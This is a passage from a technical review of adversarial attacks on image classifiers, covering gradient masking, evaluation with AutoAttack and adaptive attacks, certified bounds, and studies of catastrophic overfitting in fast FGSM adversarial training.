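| 3, 4, 1 | 1.35 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 300, 400, 100 | 100 | 100/300 = 0.33 |

In the second row, the cross-entropy loss gives an attacker no usable gradient, while the margin-ratio loss works as well as it did before the rescaling.

An attack can increase this ratio loss for a while without getting closer to causing a misclassification. For example, if the third logit in the first row falls from 1 to −4, the loss rises from −0.8 to −0.4, but the correct class's logit is still 4 above the next highest. Rescaling also doesn't help when the loss is jagged or the defence makes random changes internally.

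Running four attacks helps because their weaknesses differ. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, ran each part separately against feature scattering, a form of adversarial training that also uses strong label smoothing. At ε = 8/255, the network's accuracy was:

| Dataset | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 48.9% | 40.8% | 59.1% |
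| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| SVHN | 24.5% | 20.2% | 15.8% | 65.7% |

On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin ratio cut the measured accuracy from 44.8% to 3.0%. Square Attack beat APGD-CE on two datasets but was by far the weakest attack on SVHN.

AutoAttack makes less difference when a network's gradients are informative. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracies for ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack. For twelve of them at ε = 4/255, accuracy was 1.9 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. Differences of this size can still change a ranking. One network led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack, a gap of seven images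 out of 1,000.

AutoAttack is fixed, so it can't adapt to a defence that defeats all four of its parts. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. A loss such as the gap between two logits is a difference of two terms, and if one term has a much larger gradient, an attack on the loss mostly follows that term. The later attack therefore attacks the terms separately.

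### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed several results that suggest masked gradients, and other researchers made the list a standard check. Each result comes from a comparison whose outcome we can predict if the attack works properly.

A one-step attack such as FGSM shouldn't beat a many-step attack such as PGD, because PGD works within the same perturbation limit and can correct its direction after each step. If FGSM fools the network on images that PGD leaves correctly classified, PGD has missed adversarial examples.

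Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones, since an attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack. If transferred examples or a gradient-free search work better than gradient-based attacks, the network's gradient is probably misleading.

An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should succeed on every image, because it could replace the image with a picture of something else. Raising the budget should never lower the success rate, since a larger budget still allows every smaller change. If the success rate levels off well below 100% as the budget grows, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist.

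Random sampling is a very inefficient way to search thousands of dimensions, so if it finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, those examples must be common and the gradient attack is missing them.

These signs exposed masking in networks not designed to resist attacks. Differentially private training limits how much each training image can affect the weights and adds random noise, so that the trained network reveals little about any one image. Earlier experiments had suggested that it might also make networks robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the tests on MNIST. With strong noise and a loose limit on each image's influence, PGD's success against one design levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%. It also levelled off as they raised the budget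 towards 0.5, where every attack should succeed. With the same settings, PGD's success against the second design did not level off in this way. After adding a gradient-free attack and transferred examples, Boenisch and colleagues concluded that private training tended to make networks less robust.

### What the signs miss

Warning signs can show that an attack has failed, but an attack can also fail without them. Gomes ran several of these comparisons on CIFAR-10 networks. In the table, "gradient clipping" is ordinary training with a cap on the gradients that update the weights, and "adversarial interpolation" is a published form of adversarial training. The budget is 8/255 except in the column for unlimited PGD.

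| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Unlimited PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| PGD training at 16/255 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |

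Gomes judged that six networks in the full set masked their gradients, including the first four here. Unlimited PGD reached complete success on five of the six. As with Shafahi and colleagues' networks, an unlimited attack's success is little evidence that the same attack works within a small budget.

The comparison with SPSA, the gradient-free attack, was no more reliable. SPSA beat PGD by half a point on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, but by two points on the PGD-trained network, which Gomes did not consider masked. On the network with gradient clipping, PGD beat both FGSM and SPSA, always succeeded when the perturbation size was unlimited, and succeeded more often when the budget rose to 16/255. That network passed all four comparisons, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 11.5% to zero.

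Gomes proposed a large gap between the results of FGSM and the strongest available attack as another sign of masking. This sign identifies the collapsed FGSM-trained network (73.0% against 0.0%) and the other three masked networks in the table. But checking for it requires running the stronger attack, so it is mainly a reason not to trust FGSM and offers little as a shortcut.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a direct counterexample to the list in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise, in amounts learned during training, to a network's weights or internal signals. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the warning signs. Popovic and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that classified 100 ImageNet categories. Under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255, the original network kept 50.9%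 accuracy, while a version with noisy weights kept 60.6%. They then averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at every step, using the expectation over transformation method described earlier. The noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the original network's 50.9%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

A tester using the list would have missed this because noise hampers several attacks at once. PGD still did better than FGSM on the noisy network (60.6% against 71.2%), as expected, but both attacks were weaker than they would have been with an accurate gradient. Popovic and colleagues relied on the inventors' report that the defence passes the list and did not repeat every check on their own networks, which weakens the counterexample somewhat. The counterexample also concerns only the gain from the noise. The remaining 44.5% comes largely from adversarial training, so a network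 can be partly robust and partly masked.

### FGSM training with label smoothing

When a defence adds noise at test time, an attacker has an obvious reason to average the gradient. Naseer and colleagues built a harder case by combining the two kinds of defence this report covers. They applied a large random change to each training image, then one FGSM step, and clipped the result to within 8/255 of the original. They trained the network on these images with strongly smoothed labels, which gave the correct class a probability of only 0.25.

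Without label smoothing, PGD reduced a small network trained with FGSM to about 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Stronger smoothing raised accuracy under PGD to about 75%, and accuracy on clean images stayed high. The effect largely disappeared when Naseer and colleagues trained on ten-step examples instead, so the masking came from combining label smoothing with one-step training.

To expose it, they used a second network without masked gradients as a guide. Their attack still computes gradients through the defended network, but its loss has two extra aims. It pushes the defended network's logits away from those for the clean image and towards those that the guide network gives for the altered image. It also uses the guide's logits to rescale the cross-entropy loss. With larger networks, the results at ε = 8/255 were:

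| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Logit-gap loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 86.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM with smoothing | 93.4% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 60.2% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM with smoothing | 74.2% | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |

All four networks used smoothed labels. On CIFAR-10, the one-step network appears 26 points more robust than the PGD-trained one under ordinary PGD, but it is 15 points less robust under the guided attack. Changing only the loss lowered the one-step networks' measured robustness by eight points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, which would have been enough to reveal part of the problem. The PGD-trained networks lost only about two points under the guided attack, as we would expect if their gradients were sound.

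Naseer and colleagues also give a proof that label smoothing weakens gradients. However, the proof compares the gradients used to train the network, while an attacker computes the loss with the unsmoothed label. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the proof.

### Looking at the loss and at the attack

Other diagnostics help show why an attack stops. The simplest is a plot of the loss. The tester picks one direction from an image towards a known adversarial example and a random direction at right angles to it, then computes the loss at many points on the plane they define. A smooth surface suggests that PGD should work, a jagged one suggests that it won't, and a flat one suggests saturation. The plot shows only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the tester already needs an adversarial example to choose the first direction.

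Gomes wanted to measure how much a network masks its gradients, as validation accuracy is used to measure how much it overfits. One candidate is the average length of the input gradient. Gomes expected masked networks to have longer gradients because their loss rises sharply near the image. That fits FGSM-trained networks but not defensive distillation, which makes most gradients vanish, so no single threshold works for both. Another candidate is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which Tramèr and colleagues had used in 2017. This measure uses PGD to estimate the best direction, so if PGD fails too, agreement between the two directions means little.

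Maura Pintor and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), examined the record of the attack itself. A zero gradient gives the attack no direction to follow, so the tester should change the loss. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack stopped too early. An attack may also pass through an adversarial example but return a later image that the network classifies correctly. The tester can fix this by saving the best image found at any step. These faults are easy to detect and fix, so the checks are useful even for a sound defence.

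Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing an attack on a problem with a known answer. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe the method:

1. Replace the final layer of the defended network with a new one that has random weights.
2. Train only this layer, so that every test image has a nearby image, within the budget, that the new classifier puts in a different class.
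3. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new classifier.
4. Count how often it finds an adversarial example.

The tester has planted an adversarial example near every image, so any failure to find one is due to the attack. The new classifier has two classes, and the tester adjusts it so that random search won't find the examples too easily. A low score is strong evidence against the original test, but a high score is weaker evidence for it, because the new final layer may have removed whatever was masking the gradient in the old one.

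### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan designed "Ensemble everything everywhere" to make classifiers robust without adversarial training. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise. Extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each produce a set of logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax first shifts each layer's logits so that its highest-scoring class scores zero. It then shifts each class's scores so that the highest score from any layer is zero, and takes each class's third-highest score across the layers. This is meant to stop a large error in one layer from deciding the answer.

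Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. They also started from a blank image and changed it without limit to raise the score for "cat", and the result had cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, so the result suggested that the defence's gradients were meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the results published with the code. But the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples in Zimmermann's test. A plot of the loss had many spikes. It became much smoother when the researchers fixed the random choices. Averaging over many random draws also smoothed it, though small spikes remained.

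Zhang and colleagues then built an attack in stages. CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, so changes to the other layers often have no effect on the output. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial examples on that version of the network, and tested them on the real defence. The table shows how accuracy fell as they added each improvement.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
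|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a logit-gap loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even PGD with many steps did better than AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps partly averaged out the noise. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, but the sampling error of about three points either way can't explain a fall of 51 points on CIFAR-10. The published 72% came from a larger network whose weights were not public, so the retest doesn't measure that network directly. It does show that AutoAttack greatly overstates the robustness of this design, and that a network can have gradients that look meaningful to people and still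 have very little robustness to small changes.

The attackers also made a mistake in an earlier version of the retest. They ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's 8/255 limit from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. The changes could add up, and some were ten times larger than the defence allowed. An upper bound on robust accuracy is valid only if the adversarial examples stay within the limit. Fort found the error, and for the corrected version Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and checked them against the originals with a separate program.

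### Automated re-testing

None of the methods that defeated this defence was new, and Zhang and colleagues remark that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known techniques rigorously. That makes it a natural task to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language-model agents could do it. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples. The agent breaks the defence if these examples reduce accuracy to less than half of what it was on the original images.

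The benchmark has 75 defences, 24 of which come from a teaching course whose creators rewrote published defences to be short and easy to read. The other 51 are real research code. To find them, the benchmark's creators narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 suitable ones and could run the defences from only 46. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions, which would also stop a human tester.

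The agent first gets the defence to classify images, then makes the computation differentiable, runs FGSM to see whether the gradient is useful, and finally extends the attack to PGD. In March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these four stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, respectively. Old software caused many of the failures in the early stages, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. In the later stages, agents could follow an obfuscated gradient but never worked out how to repair it.

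Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version in July 2025.

| Agent | Date of result | Real defences broken | Teaching defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

These appear to be the latest published scores. The models tested are now more than a year old, and scores rose rapidly between March and July, so current models would probably do better. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some defences work. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD, would narrowly avoid being counted as broken. An agent's low score is therefore weak evidence about any particular defence, whereas a successful attack is easy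 to verify.

In April 2026, Talluri released a tool that checks for masking before running a large collection of attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the cases it flagged as masked were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the tool missed. A quicker score for screening networks also ranked them much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, so about nine in ten pairs came out in the same order. But AutoAttack overrated "Ensemble everything everywhere" by 51 points on CIFAR-10, so agreement with it is only limited evidence that the score is accurate. Talluri worked alone, and the results still need independent confirmation.

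### What certified bounds add

Even a well-designed attack can miss adversarial examples that a better one would find. A certified bound rules this out by proving that no perturbation up to a given size can change the model's prediction. Masked gradients can't inflate the bound because computing it doesn't involve searching for adversarial examples.

One method tracks the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take. The 100-input classifier from earlier has a score of 2 and weights of size 0.1. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.15, the score can move by at most 100 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5, so it stays between 0.5 and 3.5 and the answer can't change. At 0.25 the range is −0.5 to 4.5, which doesn't prove that the answer stays the same. Multiplying the weights by 100, which masked the gradient, changes neither conclusion. The ranges are exact for this linear classifier,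 but they become too wide in a deep network because the method assumes all units can reach their extremes together.

Randomised smoothing works with large networks. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an image, often 1,000 or more, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class would receive at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

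R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It is also modest, since on CIFAR-10 a distance of 0.32 covers L∞ changes of only about 1.5/255.

An attack gives an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower limit. If a certificate covers 30% of test images and the best attack leaves 50% correctly classified, the true figure lies between 30% and 50%. These limits hold only if the software is correct. Talluri notes that the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

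## 2020–2026: The sudden collapse of one-step training

By 2018, FGSM training had a poor reputation because networks trained with it often failed against PGD. PGD training worked but was slow, and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took about 83 hours to train on a single graphics card. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived the one-step method by starting the step from a random point. They reported that minutes of training gave robustness close to that of PGD training. They also found that the method could fail suddenly partway through training, which they named catastrophic overfitting.

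### The random start

The idea came from "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Free training uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to move the perturbation by an FGSM step. It repeats each batch several times, then carries the last perturbation over to the next batch. The resulting networks withstood PGD, although training used only FGSM steps. Wong and colleagues noticed that, unlike ordinary FGSM training, this method didn't start at the clean image. A perturbation made for one batch has no obvious relevance to the next, so they guessed that almost any other starting point would work.

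For each batch, their procedure is:

1. Draw a random change for every pixel value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the randomly changed image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip the total change to between −ε and ε.
5. Update the weights using the loss on the resulting image.

If η is the random change, the final perturbation is

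δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

This takes no more computation per batch than FGSM training without clean images.

In Tramèr and colleagues' earlier version, the random step and the gradient step were each ε/2, so each pixel's total change was always −ε, 0 or ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Wong and colleagues trained ten networks this way, and their accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With a uniformly random start and a full-sized step, the average was 86.2% and the standard deviation was 0.75 points.

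They tested each network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using 50-step PGD from ten random starts. All the networks in the rows below were trained with the same speed-up techniques.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
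| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free training | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues recommended a step of 1.25ε (10/255 for ε = 8/255). They concluded that one-step training was as effective as PGD training, but this is true only when it is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training. With the same speed-ups, PGD training scored 4.6 points higher than one-step training.

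The speed-ups also account for most of the saving in time. One was a learning rate that rises and then falls during training, which reduced the number of epochs (passes through the training set), and the other was lower-precision arithmetic. One-step training took about 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, and PGD training took about 17. Changing the attack therefore made training less than three times faster, and the rest of the reduction from 83 hours came from the speed-ups and a different network.

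On ImageNet, one-step training with a random start took 12 hours on four graphics cards, while free training took 52. One-step training had nearly the same robust accuracy as free training at 2/255 (43.4% and 43.3%) and slightly lower robust accuracy at 4/255 (30.2% and 31.1%). Its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower.

FGSM training had produced masked gradients before. To test whether it had done so again, Wong and colleagues checked two small MNIST networks with a program that determines exactly whether any change within a given budget alters the network's answer. At a budget of 0.1, it proved 96.8% of digits safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The program was too slow to check larger networks or the budget of 0.3 used in training.

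### What happens during a collapse

In every failed variant that Wong and colleagues tried, the network became moderately robust, then its accuracy under PGD fell to 0% within a couple of epochs. The network had overfitted to the attack used in training. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on the training images and worse on new ones, because here the network lost its robustness on the training images too.

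Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a typical case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The collapse would have looked like an improvement to anyone who measured accuracy only under FGSM, the attack used in training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the event at a finer scale. This single-author preprint repeats plain FGSM training, without a random start, on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Measured once per epoch, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches and compared the last healthy copy with the next one:

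| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The FGSM step no longer pointed even roughly towards the examples that PGD found. FGSM examples no longer fooled the network, so it was in effect training on clean images, and its clean accuracy rose.

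A weak multi-step attack also failed to reveal the collapse. Accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255, while it collapsed under ten-step PGD. The shorter attack could move a pixel by only 6/255, which would explain a smaller fall in accuracy but not a rise. Wong and colleagues proposed a safeguard that runs five-step PGD on one batch after each epoch and stops training if accuracy drops. It worked in their experiments, but it may not detect the collapse if a tester shortens the attack to save time.

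The collapse was more gradual than it appears in the per-epoch figures. Pan found that the cosine between the two directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Images also became vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the initially robust validation images did so at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to have a smaller margin in favour of the correct class. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

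### Diversity or a smaller step?

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked because it varied the training examples. FGSM from the clean image always changes a pixel value by the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A random start produces changes of varying size. A step of 16/255 removes this variety because it moves any starting value between −8/255 and 8/255 to one of those limits. Training with that step collapsed, which is consistent with their explanation.

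Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by modifying PGD training. They ran ten-step PGD as usual, then pushed every pixel change out to exactly −ε or ε before training on the image. If full-sized changes caused the collapse, this network should have collapsed too, but its accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

They argued that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller on average. Part of the gradient step merely cancels the random change, and clipping removes some of the rest. If a = α/ε, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is

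ε · √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

For the recommended a = 1.25, this is 0.89ε, or about 7.1/255, and for a = 2 it is the full 8/255. FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so the smaller perturbation should be closer to the most damaging perturbation of its size.

If so, FGSM should work without randomness when the step is shorter. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Random-start training reached 45.6%, and plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.4%.

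The random start only raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 0%. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM.

Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, however. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which some of the same researchers avoided collapse with noisy perturbations larger than FGSM's.

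### Loss of local linearity

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

The value is 1 if the loss is linear. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, the value fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD.

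To see what makes a network so nonlinear, they trained a tiny one, with a single layer of four filters, at ε = 10/255, and it collapsed too. One filter had become a Laplace filter, which responds to edges and strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

The ReLUs let a filter act only at the positions in the image where its output is positive. Suppose the Laplace filter's output is positive at 2 of 100 positions in the clean image, and noise too faint to matter to a person makes it positive at 50, including one of the original two. If every position has equal weight, the cosine between the gradients at the clean and noisy images is 1/√(2 × 50) = 0.1. The gradient at the clean image therefore contains almost no information about the positions that the noise switched on.

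This account also explains why training starts well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 for a very wide one-layer network with random weights, and their untrained ResNet-18 started at 0.85. FGSM is therefore accurate at first and becomes inaccurate only after training changes the weights.

Training that keeps the gradients aligned prevents the collapse, so the link between linearity and collapse is more than a correlation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the training images also prevents it, and attributes this to better local linearity rather than more varied data. Neither result explains why an ordinary network becomes nonlinear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

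### A higher loss partway along the step

One-step training uses only the largest perturbation along the line from the clean image to the end of the FGSM step. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, argue that this distorts the decision boundary, so that the network classifies the image correctly at the end of the step but wrongly at points before it. The earlier one-dimensional example, in which the loss rises to 2 and returns to 0, has this shape. Their training method based on this observation prevented the collapse.

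Several experiments found the distortion. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots it in an FGSM-trained network. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) found that smaller perturbations normally do less damage than larger ones, but more after a collapse. Wong and colleagues' PGD attacks also suggest it, because more of the pixel changes ended between zero and the limit against a collapsed network than against a robust one.

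*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by the size of the input gradient. As the step grew, networks trained on the subsets with large gradients collapsed first, and the loss peaked in the middle of the budget. The images in these subsets may be mostly the same ones that failed early in Pan's runs, because in the two-class formula given earlier, the loss gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is higher when the correct class has a small lead.

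The distortion is well documented, but training only on full-sized perturbations doesn't seem sufficient to cause it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's modified PGD training also used only full-sized perturbations, and the network stayed robust. The problem arises when the perturbation's direction is also computed in a single step, because the network can then change where that step leads.

### Features in the data

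Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues asked what drives a network towards this state, and argued that observing collapses could not settle it. They instead tried to cause one where it would not normally occur. To every CIFAR-10 image they added a faint pattern that depended only on the image's class:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Each pattern v(y) consists of broad patches of +1 and −1, and β sets its strength. The pattern makes the class very easy to identify, but an attacker can weaken it. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, for example, the attacker can reduce the pattern's strength to 2/255, and variation in the image may then hide it.

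FGSM training on the original images was stable at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. With the patterns added, the outcome depended on their strength:

- If β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and robustness was about the same as before.
- If β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.
- If β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

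Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the networks on images with the correct pattern, no pattern, or another class's pattern. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied almost entirely on the patterns. Those trained with PGD used both the patterns and the pictures. Those trained with FGSM also used both until about epoch 8, when they collapsed and reverted to the patterns.

They propose that a robust network has to combine easy clues with harder ones, which requires a more curved loss, and that this curvature makes FGSM inaccurate. In their account, once FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, training no longer rewards the harder clues, and the network drops them.

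Their curvature measurements fit this. The curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off under PGD but shot up under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. As a control, they removed everything in each picture that overlapped with the patterns, so the two kinds of clue no longer interacted. The curvature then stayed low, and training did not collapse at any combination of β and ε they tried.

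Added patterns are artificial, so this proves that features can cause a collapse and not that they cause the usual one. A second experiment came closer to the natural case. It removed the fine detail from CIFAR-10 images, without adding anything:

| Training | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
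| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

The change to the data prevented the collapse at 8/255 but had no effect at 16/255, so fine detail is at most part of the cause. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say they are confident that features are the main trigger across datasets, which is a somewhat stronger claim than these results support.

They also saw a collapse that PGD didn't detect. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, PGD couldn't find adversarial examples for some networks trained with added patterns, but AutoAttack could. As with Pan's three-step attack, the distortion that defeats FGSM can also defeat a stronger attack.

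### A backdoor-like shortcut

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images, so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. They suggest that in one-step training the FGSM perturbation acts as a trigger for the correct class, and that one part of the network responds to the trigger while another responds to the picture.

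This is close to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016. The new claim is that the FGSM pattern has a component shared by all images of a class, and that it travels through a separate pathway.

Zhao and colleagues first compared the directions of the FGSM perturbations for different classes, using random-start training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. Each class had its own distribution of directions at epoch 5, before the collapse, but the distributions overlapped completely at epoch 20, after it. They concluded that the gradient now came mainly from a pathway unrelated to the image's content.

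The result is hard to reconcile with a class-specific trigger, which has to differ between classes. Both can be true only if the shared component is too small to show in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues do describe the collapse as a weak-trigger case, which is consistent with this explanation.

They looked for this component by keeping a running average of the perturbation directions for each class, then adding a term to training that depends on each perturbation's distance from its class average. At the end of ordinary random-start training, accuracy was 80.8% on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0.0% under ten-step PGD. With the added term, training did not collapse, and the figures were 73.3%, 44.2% and 34.0%. The class averages evidently affect training, but many other changes to the perturbation also prevent a collapse, so this is only indirect evidence for a trigger. The network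 trained with the added term still wasn't very robust, with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Weight drift

Pan explains the collapse through the path the weights take during training. Pan kept a moving average of the weights, updated after each batch to 99.95% of the previous average plus 0.05% of the current weights. The network with these averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse.

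Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(s) = w̄ + s · (w − w̄), with s from 0 to 1

At each point, Pan recomputed the FGSM examples, the training loss and the accuracy under PGD. For the six pairs of weights saved after the collapse, the robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value between s = 0 and s = 1. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along any line. Pan concluded that the movement that destroys robustness barely changes the loss, so training does not push the weights back.

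This is partly expected, because the moving average replaces only about 5% of its content in 100 batches and would lag behind any change that fast. The eleven earlier CIFAR-10 runs with a collapse are more informative, because in seven of them the averaged weights never collapsed during the rest of training.

The flat training loss also needs careful interpretation, because Pan trained with strongly smoothed labels. Under the usual definition of a smoothing strength of 0.4, the loss is about 1.44 for a perfect fit and 2.30 for an even guess among ten classes. Starting from a loss of 1.8, a change of 7.5% would be 0.135, or about a sixth of that range, which is small compared with the loss of robustness but not negligible.

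The movement has also not been shown to be random. Pan's argument for averaging assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, and Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in these measurements. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which also looks more like steady drift in one direction than random movement.

### Which explanations are compatible

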